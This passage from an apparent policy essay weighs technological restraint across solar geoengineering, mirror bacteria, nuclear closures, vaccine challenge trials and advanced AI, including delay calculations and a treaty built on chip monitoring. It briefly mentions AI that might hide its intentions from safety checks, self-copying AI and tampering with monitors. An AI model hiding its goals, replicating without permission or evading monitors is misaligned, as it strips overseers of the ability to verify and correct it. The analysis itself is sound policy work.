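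No single country could collect the whole benefit. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, roughly 1% of its lowest figure for the worldwide gain, and neighbours might blame that country whenever a monsoon failed. A government could forgo that gain out of ordinary caution. Korzekwa concedes that uncertainty about who could capture the value is the biggest reason to doubt that cases like this show strong resistance to temptation.

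He is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology, since the particles work quickly and warming has not yet become very costly. The small amount of research is harder to explain. Opponents objected to experiments partly because nobody had shown the method to be safe, but much of that evidence could only come from experiments. The norm was strongest against experiments, and it blocked work that carried almost no physical risk.

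### Start-ups and governments enter the field

When SCoPEx ended, the economist Gernot Wagner warned that responsible researchers who held back would leave "ample room for irresponsible actors" (Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). The American start-up Make Sunsets had already begun releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in Baja California in 2022. It had no academic reputation to lose and no research grant that anyone could withdraw. Mexico's government said it would prohibit geoengineering, and the company stopped working there. It has carried on in the United States, selling "cooling credits".

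Professional disapproval did not stop Make Sunsets, but the company is tiny. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports that the company, by its own figures, took in $10,328 in November 2026 and had about $527,000 left. At this size, it is a better example of defying a norm than of changing the climate.

Stardust Solutions is a more serious test. Two physicists who had worked for the Israeli government founded it in 2023, and it has raised $75 million. SRM360's *What’s New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* reports that this is more than any single government or philanthropist has spent or committed. Stardust has developed silica particles, some with a core of calcium carbonate, the main mineral in eggshells. It estimates that a million tonnes a year would cool the world by about half a degree and cost $10 billion, according to Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a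 Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026), which cites CNN. David Keith, a geoengineering researcher at the University of Chicago who supports more research in the field, thinks the company greatly overstates its confidence that its particles are safer than sulphur. He also says that secret technology and a profit motive conflict with the openness such research needs.

Even Stardust has so far stayed within part of the old norm. Hiar and Mathiesen (2025), in *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, reported that it planned to test its particles aboard a plane in April 2026. According to SRM360, the plane would draw in stratospheric air and the experiment would run on board, essentially without releasing particles. In September La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global* reported that the company had done only laboratory tests, which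 suggests the flight had not taken place. Stardust wants governments as customers, so it has a commercial reason to avoid the hostility that Make Sunsets provoked. E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* describes six studies in which Stardust disclosed its particles after years of secrecy, though other scientists had not yet reviewed the studies.

Governments are also funding solar geoengineering research. SRM360 counts $64.2 million from the British government, much of it through ARIA, an agency that funds unusual research. Britain accounts for 94% of the money governments have committed to the field from 2026 onwards, although little is known about China's plans. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on climate interventions in Reykjavik. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasts the summit with the mood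 a few years earlier, when hundreds of researchers signed a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) reports that politicians in the United States and the European Union are also considering the technology, mostly in private.

Supporters and opponents of research interpret these events differently. Wagner's warning implies that a norm against careful experiments helps reckless people. Bruggink, Low and colleagues, in *Solar geoengineering for profit*, ask why advocates of the research should be surprised that companies have followed it. Supporters can point to Make Sunsets, which started while Harvard's experiment was stalled, and opponents can point to Stardust, whose founders could draw on years of published research.

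The norm against research and discussion has weakened a great deal, but nobody has deployed particles on a scale that would affect the climate. This is partly because spreading a million tonnes a year would take a large fleet of high-altitude aircraft, which other governments would notice. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the climate. But Lazard writes in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and companies increasingly approach geoengineering as a source of strategic advantage. Scientists' disapproval would do little to restrain a government that saw it that way.

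### Bans by American states

As scientists became more open to research, some American politicians tried to ban solar geoengineering altogether. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Most of the bills fail. In the 2026 session, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills and one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*.

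Some supporters of these bans wrongly believe that the trails behind aircraft contain chemicals secretly sprayed on people. Others reasonably object to anyone altering the weather without their consent. Florida made some kinds of geoengineering a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. Hester and Segall found no documented violations, but nobody had attempted geoengineering there before the ban either.

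A state ban on stratospheric particles would do little against a determined company. The particles spread around the world, so a release from the next state has the same effect as one at home. In the leakage formula, k is 1, and if the company moves, L is also 1 and the ban achieves nothing. The ban may still discourage a university researcher who cannot easily move. Hester and Segall would prefer state permits, which would let officials allow a harmless experiment, demand its results and stop a large release. The federal government has no such system. Its main law on weather modification requires people to report what they do but gives the agency receiving the reports no power to stop them.

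### Mirror life

Biologists started worrying about mirror life much earlier, before anyone could make it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things nearly always use only one. Proteins contain left-handed amino acids, for example, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such molecules and could reproduce.

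A mirror bacterium might also be very hard to stop. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria recognise many of their targets by shape, so both might fail to recognise it. It could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, but if it were sufficiently robust, it might still spread through people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Science* and an accompanying 299-page technical report. They included Nobel laureates, immunologists, ecologists and people who worked on synthetic cells and mirror molecules. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several had previously regarded creating a mirror organism as a long-term goal. They concluded that nobody should create one without convincing evidence that it would be safe. They thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away and would take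 a large investment.

The response has consisted mostly of statements. In February 2025, nearly 100 people at a conference called the Spirit of Asilomar signed an appeal that repeated the scientists' position. At further meetings that year in Paris and Manchester, according to ECOticias, people largely agreed that a living mirror microbe would be dangerous but debated what to do about earlier stages of the research. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at a British think tank, told the magazine he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning.

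Several organisations took up the subject in 2026, though none of them can make rules that bind laboratories. In February, WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warned that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria, and listed mirror genomes as a possible step. In March, the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several basic parts, including enzymes, as quoted in Science Focus. The board considered mirror molecules a low risk and self-replicating mirror life an extraordinarily high one, according to the United Nations University (UNU). In July, the research institute RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and specialists met again in Singapore in September, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language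 news report.

Some scientists think that the warning overstated the danger. The American Association of Immunologists' news service reported that a Dr Perrin criticised it for not discussing in more depth how the immune system might respond and the many drugs that might work (AAI, 2025). British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure could help a bacterium escape immune defences but could also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who helped write the technical report, replied to such doubts that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed because an accident could devastate the whole world. His argument is a good reason to wait, but it does not show how likely such an accident would be.

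Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, list more stable medicines, long-term information storage and new bioengineering tools among the hoped-for benefits of mirror bacteria. Chemists can pursue some of these without making anything that reproduces, but better mirror molecules also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell, much as scientists learned from research cloning nearly everything they would need to clone a baby.

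### Why it is easier to stop early

Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts began warning about them. No one has made a mirror bacterium, and by most accounts it would bring few benefits. A government that released one as a weapon could not easily protect its own people from it. If the danger is as great as the scientists fear, the incentives resemble Grace's suicide race, in which nobody gains by building the technology, even if a rival builds it.

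Few people would lose much from a halt to mirror-life research today, because no large company depends on mirror life for its profits and few scientists have built careers on making it. The experts who know the most about how to make it are among those asking others not to. They also have time to work out rules. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that most experts expect mirror organisms to become feasible in one to three decades.

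For the same reasons, the agreement so far is weak evidence that restraint works. A real test would begin only when a laboratory could make a mirror bacterium and wanted to. Requiring evidence of safety could also make a moratorium permanent. With recombinant DNA, scientists could test altered bacteria on mice in a sealed building. They can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but fully testing a mirror bacterium would require making one, which is what they are trying to avoid.

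### When money or outsiders arrive

All three efforts relied on people who needed their colleagues' good opinion and, usually, a public grant. A company that funds its own experiment may need only a site. If the site's owner is as likely to agree as to refuse, the chance that the experiment goes ahead rises from 6% to 50%, even though nobody's opinion of it has changed. Companies also have reasons to keep their methods secret, which prevents other scientists from noticing a danger in time to object.

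Commercial competition soon tested the recombinant DNA rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to copy the insulin gene, used a ring of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the result and repeated the work with an approved one. The NIH's rules bound companies only if they took federal money. Many other companies followed them voluntarily while Congress was considering laws that would have covered everybody. Congress passed none, and the NIH loosened its rules before most of the industry had developed. We therefore don't know how long companies would have accepted strict rules that cost them money.

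Insiders, including Crutzen, also helped weaken the taboo on geoengineering. Many climate researchers changed their minds about it because the world kept getting warmer, and a norm that rests on a judgement of risks should change when the risks do. Korzekwa, writing about AI, doubts that a taboo can work as well in a field that already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers in it. By then, researchers who stop have to give up their existing work, whereas earlier they would only have had to choose a different project.

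The harm a few defectors can do depends on the technology. Make Sunsets can ignore climate scientists without measurably changing the temperature, but a single laboratory that made and released a mirror bacterium might do irreversible harm. An appeal to professional conscience is therefore a much weaker safeguard against mirror life than it was against geoengineering. Some current proposals would also reach people who don't care what biologists think. The Straits Times article, for example, calls for suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which could stop a well-funded customer who has no reputation to protect.

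## What restraint costs

Biologists who hold off on making mirror bacteria expect to lose little by it. Other kinds of restraint have caused large losses, and even a ban that everybody obeys can be a mistake if what people do instead is worse. Holding back on geoengineering may prove to be such a mistake, but most of the benefits it would give up lie decades ahead. Nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, are more useful examples because restraint has probably already led to deaths.

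### Nuclear power and the fuel burned instead

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy had shut its last plants by 1990. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and its last three in April 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but utilities there cancelled more than a hundred planned reactors as costs climbed and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

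Safety rules explain part of the rise in the cost of building nuclear plants. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a retitled version of Korzekwa's essay on technological temptations, attributes a tenfold increase in American construction costs to safety oversight. That claim is probably too strong. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers on site, contributed over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Both safety rules and bad management can add to these expenses.

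Korzekwa argues more persuasively that restraint limits learning. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a steady fraction. Once countries built fewer plants and tried fewer designs, engineers had less chance to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. A restriction can therefore keep a technology expensive, which gives people another reason not to build it.

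Most estimates of the lives lost start from deaths per unit of electricity. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson calculated that pollution from European coal plants killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), compared with 2.8 for gas and under 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so burning coal instead would kill about 200 people a year, and burning gas about 22. The true rate for coal could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to four times it, or about 50 to nearly 800 deaths a year.

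In 2013, Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen applied rates like these to the whole world and concluded that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that people would otherwise have burned fossil fuels. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that countries could have invested in efficiency and renewable energy instead. This objection is reasonable for forecasts but weaker for the 1970s, when solar panels were far too expensive to replace a power station.

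The German closures allow a closer estimate because researchers can compare how much power plants ran with how much they would probably have run if the reactors had stayed open. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha predicted the latter for each plant with a statistical model trained on hourly records. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They used the extra pollution and the number of people living downwind to estimate about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They estimated the total cost at roughly $12 billion a year in an early version of the paper and €3–8 billion a year in the version published in 2022, so the figure depends a good deal on method.

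Defenders of the closures reply that German renewable output grew by more than nuclear output fell. But if the reactors had kept running, the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal. The reply works only if the closures helped renewables grow. They may have, since the German anti-nuclear movement also campaigned for renewable subsidies, but nobody can say how much of the growth depended on the closures.

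After Fukushima, Japan idled all its reactors and imported fossil fuels to replace them, which raised the price of electricity. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people then used less heating. They estimated that the higher prices led to at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in cities with 28% of the population, not counting deaths from air pollution.

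We have to weigh these deaths against the accidents that closures prevent. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Other estimates, which include lightly exposed people across Europe, run to tens of thousands. These larger figures depend on the assumption that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk of cancer. Korzekwa has the impression that most scientists reject the radiation models American regulators use, but he may be mistaken, since the US National Academies endorsed the assumption of proportionate risk in 2006. Even so, at 1,100 deaths a year, the German closures would have killed 4,000 people in under four years. A second Chernobyl was also never likely in Germany, where reactors had a safer design.

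None of the people who died from the extra coal smoke can be identified, and many were probably already old or ill. The estimates could be several times too high or too low. Even so, it is hard to find plausible assumptions under which Germany saved lives by closing reactors before coal plants.

### Trials that infect volunteers

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give some people the vaccine and others a placebo, then wait to see who catches the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main Covid-19 trial in late July 2020 with about 44,000 volunteers. By mid-November, 170 had fallen ill, of whom 162 had received the placebo. In a challenge trial, researchers could have deliberately exposed perhaps a hundred volunteers to the virus, some vaccinated and some not, and compared them within weeks.

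Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, using 25 different pathogens, but many of those diseases had a reliable treatment. In 2020 Covid-19 had no cure and its long-term effects were unknown, so ethics boards were reluctant to approve such trials, even though tens of thousands of people volunteered. A healthy 25-year-old had about a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from the infection, so infecting a hundred of them would have carried about a 1% chance of a death.

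AI Impacts traces the caution partly to public anger about earlier abuses. Opponents of challenge trials often cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials deceived Black men with syphilis and left them untreated for decades. The Covid-19 volunteers, by contrast, knew what they were offering to do. Korzekwa also points to the incentives of regulators, who take the blame if they approve something harmful but get little credit for approving something good and face no consequences for the people who die while they wait.

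The first challenge trial of a Covid-19 vaccine came only after several vaccines had won approval by the usual route. AI Impacts estimates that earlier trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. For that to be true, three things had to go well:

- Researchers had to be ready before the ordinary trials finished. They first needed to grow a suitable strain and find a safe dose. Britain announced its challenge programme in October 2020 and infected its first volunteers in March 2021. At that pace, preparation would have had to begin in the spring of 2020 to beat Pfizer.
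- Regulators had to accept the results. Healthy young volunteers reveal little about how well a vaccine protects 80-year-olds, and a trial of a hundred people cannot detect rare side effects.
- Factories had to have doses ready. An earlier approval saves few lives if the vaccine still leaves the factory on the same day.

The estimate depends most on the supply of doses. Oliver Watson and colleagues calculated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.2 million a month. Delivering every dose a month sooner could have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Earlier approval alone would have saved far fewer, because manufacturers had little stock in November 2020. "Many thousands" is a cautious estimate if production could also have sped up, but we don't know whether it could.

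### When another year of delay is worth it

With reactors and vaccines, people could estimate what they were giving up. The benefits of superintelligent AI are far more speculative, but they may be much larger. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what we wanted could cure most of what kills them.

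His calculation counts only people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that success would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

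A 97% risk sounds absurd, and few people would take that gamble with their own lives. Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for this by giving extra years less value the more of them a person already has. His main interest, though, is in how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety work shrinks it, m the present yearly death rate and n the death rate after success. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

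t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)],

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. Take a 50% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year (r = 0.105). With Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, the best wait is 9.4 years.

Behind the formula is a simple comparison. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than the risk people run by waiting. (Strictly, we should multiply the waiting risk by the chance that a launch would succeed, because someone who dies while waiting loses a long life only if the launch would have worked.)

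Carlsmith accepts this logic but thinks that Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, whereas Bostrom uses 2.5%. The gap arises because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years that people have left, though most of them will die towards the end of that time. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better for a delay of a few years. Putting it into Bostrom's formula changes the answers a great deal:

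| Risk of catastrophe today | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a tenth | none | none |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest waits in the last column are overestimates, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. But changing one disputed input can still lengthen a wait from months to several years.

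Carlsmith also calls it a glaring moral omission to count only people alive today. If the aim is for humanity to reach a good future at all, the relevant risk of waiting is that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, destroys civilisation first. He puts that risk at about 0.1% a year.

Suppose that three successive years of delay would cut the risk from AI by 2 percentage points, then 1, then 0.5:

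| Year of delay | Cut in the risk from AI | Worth it at 0.75% a year? | Worth it at 0.1% a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 1 point | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 0.5 points | No | Yes |

Someone who cares only about people alive today should stop waiting after two years, because a third year would save 40 million lives on average (0.5% of 8 billion) but 60 million people would die during it. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait the third year too and, if the yearly cuts in risk kept halving, stop after five. Most people care about both and would stop somewhere in between.

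Both thresholds are based on the assumption that success ends the background danger immediately and completely. If superintelligence only halved the death rate, the deaths due to waiting would fall to 0.375% of people a year, and the third year of waiting would be worth it even for people who count only the living. Carlsmith suspects that the first years after a successful launch might still be dangerous, which would lower the 0.1% threshold in the same way. But if existing AI systems were making war or bioterrorism more likely, waiting would be more dangerous.

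He concludes that a wise and well-coordinated world would probably delay for at least a few years. But he warns supporters of restraint against demanding a pause no matter how small the danger is. At the 0.75% rate, if the total risk from AI were only 1%, removing all of it would justify waiting little more than a year.

Bostrom would put the pause as late as possible. He expects safety research to go fastest in the months after a superintelligent system exists but before it is widely used, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then wait for months or a few years. This depends on developers being able to stop when the reward is closest and their rivals are catching up. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it couldn't wait long alone.

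The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this reasoning abhorrent, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI. That is partly fair, since in some of Bostrom's models the best choice is to reach the technology sooner than we otherwise would. But Bostrom says his calculations do not support any particular policy, and he deliberately leaves out future generations so that he can study one consideration at a time.

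### Bans that never end

These calculations assume that somebody can end the delay at the right moment. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary halt to AI might easily become permanent. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. One of his examples is Germany, where the government shut down its oldest reactors in 2011 for what was meant to be three months and never let them restart. He also doubts that anyone could prove an AI system safe, because it might hide its intentions. If he is right, a law that required such proof would amount to a ban.

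Bostrom describes how this could happen without anybody intending it. The people in charge when a launch date arrives may be fairly young and healthy, which gives them good reason to wait a little longer. By the time they are old, others with the same reason to wait have replaced them. He thinks competition would usually break the cycle, so the danger is greatest when one government or international body controls the decision.

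Some moratoria end. Biologists resumed their recombinant DNA experiments after seven months, and the American pause on dangerous virus research lasted three years. In both cases, many scientists wanted to go back to work and had agreed on rules that would let them. Human cloning has stayed banned partly because few people have pushed to allow it. AI companies would have strong reasons to press for an end to a pause, which makes a permanent one less likely than the history of cloning suggests. Such pressure can fail, though, as it did when German utilities tried to keep their reactors.

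The usual remedy is an expiry date, so that the restriction lapses unless legislators renew it. But an expiry date can end a pause before the danger has passed. Carlsmith prefers safety standards that apply to each new stage of development and that developers have some way to meet. He opposes requiring formal proof or near-universal agreement, because either could take so long that the delay would do more harm than the AI.

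### Enforcement that concentrates power

Restraining AI within one country doesn't have to give anyone much new power. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft without building aircraft itself, and its inspectors can read a manufacturer's secret designs without passing them to competitors. Carlsmith thinks a regulator could treat AI companies in much the same way.

No inspector is neutral enough for hostile countries to trust. If an American project had to show its methods to international inspectors, its government would assume that China would soon have them, and China would have the same fear about its own methods reaching the United States. Governments might then merge their projects into one, or a single country might become strong enough to impose limits on the rest. In either case, a few people could control the most powerful technology in the world with nobody able to check them.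 Carlsmith counts this among his central worries about restraint. A related worry is that democracies that slowed down could lose their lead to authoritarian governments.

Barnett argues that to keep a ban going for decades, governments would have to watch almost everybody, and might need something like a world police state. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. If a ban made hardware ten times as expensive and the price went on halving every two and a half years, it would be back to its old level in a little over eight years, and by then far more people could afford to train a dangerous system. A ban on advanced chips would presumably slow the fall in prices, so eight years is probably too short. His argument is still much stronger against a ban lasting fifty years than against a pause lasting three.

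Carlsmith also points out that AI development without restraint could concentrate power in a company or in whichever government develops advanced AI first. A slower pace might give legislatures and courts time to prepare. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and making their work public, which would help but would make quick decisions harder. Exempting the armed forces from a ban would make the problem worse. Bostrom warns that this could shift AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it and the aim is more often destructive.

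### Catching up when a pause ends

If a pause stops companies from training larger AI systems but not from making better chips and methods, they will be able to make a sudden leap when it ends. Bostrom thinks such a leap could be riskier than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the same machines would provide about eight times as much effective computing power by the end of a two-year pause, even if nobody built any new ones. The estimate ranges from five to fourteen months, so the leap could be anywhere from about 3 to 28 times.

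That probably overstates the problem, because researchers find better methods partly by training large systems, which a pause would prevent. A government could also lift the limit in steps, as American officials did with the recombinant DNA rules. But lifting it gradually takes patience, and a pause that collapsed because one country left the agreement would probably end all at once.

### Speeding up protection instead

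Most of these drawbacks come from stopping a technology. Sandberg prefers to put more effort into differential technology development, which means getting protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. He traces the idea to the Mohists of ancient China, who taught threatened cities to withstand sieges in the hope of making conquest impractical.

A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. It can also limit the harm the technology does, as a vaccine does, or replace it, as substitutes replaced CFCs. Encryption may be the best current example. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the codes that now protect bank accounts and private messages. Cryptographers are putting new codes into use before anyone builds one, and this protection doesn't require a ban on quantum computers.

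Funding can substantially change which technologies develop first. Governments supported solar power when it was expensive, and the price of a panel has since fallen by about 20% with every doubling of cumulative sales. Nuclear power became more expensive when countries stopped building reactors. A country worried about reactors could therefore have done better to subsidise the alternatives first and close its reactors once it no longer needed coal.

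When the goal is protection, the unilateralist's curse also becomes an advantage, because one willing funder may be enough to produce a vaccine even if all the others wrongly turn it down.

Restraint can fail because people often cannot tell in advance what a technology will do. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radio waves because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft. Even a well-understood safeguard may go unused. American commanders resented the locks on nuclear weapons, and for years they may have set the codes to all zeros.

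Safety work can also persuade people to take a risk sooner. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk. If a new safety method cut the risk from 30% to 10%, a developer who had been holding back might launch immediately, and everyone would face a 10% risk they would otherwise have avoided for a while.

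Protection and delay can work together. Sandberg suggests developing vaccines against whole families of viruses alongside risky experiments on them, and improving the screening of DNA orders. A pause would give researchers time to finish such work. Medical progress, in turn, means fewer people die during a pause. If better treatments cut the yearly death rate from 0.75% to 0.4%, the third year of delay in the example above would become worthwhile even if only people alive today count. But some dangers may have no adequate defence. Nobody yet knows how to protect wild plants and animals from a mirror bacterium, and until somebody does, faster research on protection is no substitute for not making one.

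## Restraining the development of advanced AI

A lack of interest in cloning has helped bans on it last, but demand for advanced AI is strong. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, investors have put enormous sums into building better ones, and armies want them too. The same system can write software, search for new drugs and help plan a cyberattack, so a government cannot remove the dangerous uses by banning one product. Trained systems are also easy to move, because a model is a file of numbers, called weights, that fits on an ordinary hard drive. No single authority governs every developer, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, are rivals.

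AI therefore fails two of Sandberg's three conditions for a workable ban: weak demand and a single point of decision. It meets the third unusually well, because developers of frontier AI need large, expensive and visible infrastructure. The main treaty proposals depend on that fact.

### Chips as a point of control

Developers produce a model's weights by training it, which takes an immense amount of computation. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). A data centre with that many chips can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph it.

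A few factories make virtually all of the best AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machinery. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory, which Barnett thinks would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

Frontier AI differs from encryption mainly because training it takes tens of thousands of chips, while encryption spread as code alone. A company could email its code abroad to escape a ban on training, but it would still have to find the chips there, so the leakage rate for frontier training should be low at first. Running a finished model (inference) takes only a few chips, so limits on computing power can restrain the development of new models much better than the use of existing ones.

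### A treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on this difference. Like Peter Barnett, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades.

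The treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit is strict enough that it would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they set the limit low because setting it too high could be disastrous.

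Enforcing these limits would take several steps:

1. Governments find the existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.
2. Owners move the chips into monitored data centres. Outside those centres, nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site.
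4. At each site, inspectors check whether the chips are running an old model or training a new one. At first they need constant physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of the checking.
5. Governments prohibit research that would make general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify.
6. The coalition denies chips to countries that stay outside. It answers violations with sanctions and, if those fail, disrupts the project by other means.

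The limit of 16 chips is consistent with the limits on training. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them reach 10²² operations in about a week but need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone using the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites could break the rules only very slowly.

Better methods would undo this. Ho and colleagues estimated that they cut the computing needed roughly threefold each year. At that pace, 16 chips could, four years from now, do in nine days what now takes them two years. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about as much computing as two ordinary years of progress. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

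The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to defend, and Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea. They hope inspectors can verify compliance by interviewing researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. A group of that size can still keep a secret, as the staff of the Soviet germ programme did, although no treaty gave anyone the right to interview them.

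Scher and colleagues also reject Bostrom's advice to pause as late as possible. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every small cluster that could run it. Both points are sound, so a late pause works only if developers can keep the finished system from being stolen or misused. But if the pause comes early, safety researchers have to make progress without such a system.

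### How governments could lose the option

No government has adopted this treaty, and its designers concede that the political will is missing. Peter Barnett asks whether it would still be possible if governments changed their minds in a few years. He lists fifteen developments that could make restraint harder, and rates how easily people could reverse each one:

| Could people reverse it? | Developments |
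|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI that need less computing; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult | Chips in unknown places; chip factories in many countries; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; a society that depends on AI; more countries with leading developers |
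| Possible | Tampering with monitors; political influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspectors; unwillingness to punish violators |

The political obstacles are mostly in the last row. A government that refuses inspectors today can admit them next year, but once engineers know a better way to train a model, nobody can take that knowledge away. If Barnett's ratings are right, a delay in reaching agreement does the most harm by leaving time for technical progress.

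A dangerous model would be especially hard to get rid of. Developers make many copies of the weights during training, on many chips, and the weights of the largest openly published models take up only about a terabyte. Even a company that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem.

Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes systems that could substantially help to build a more harmful successor, even if they are harmless themselves. Anthropic's models now write more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Writing code is only part of AI research, so this alone does not make the models dangerous by Barnett's definition, but it suggests that they may be close. Once developers have a model that meets the definition,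 limits on training will not be enough.

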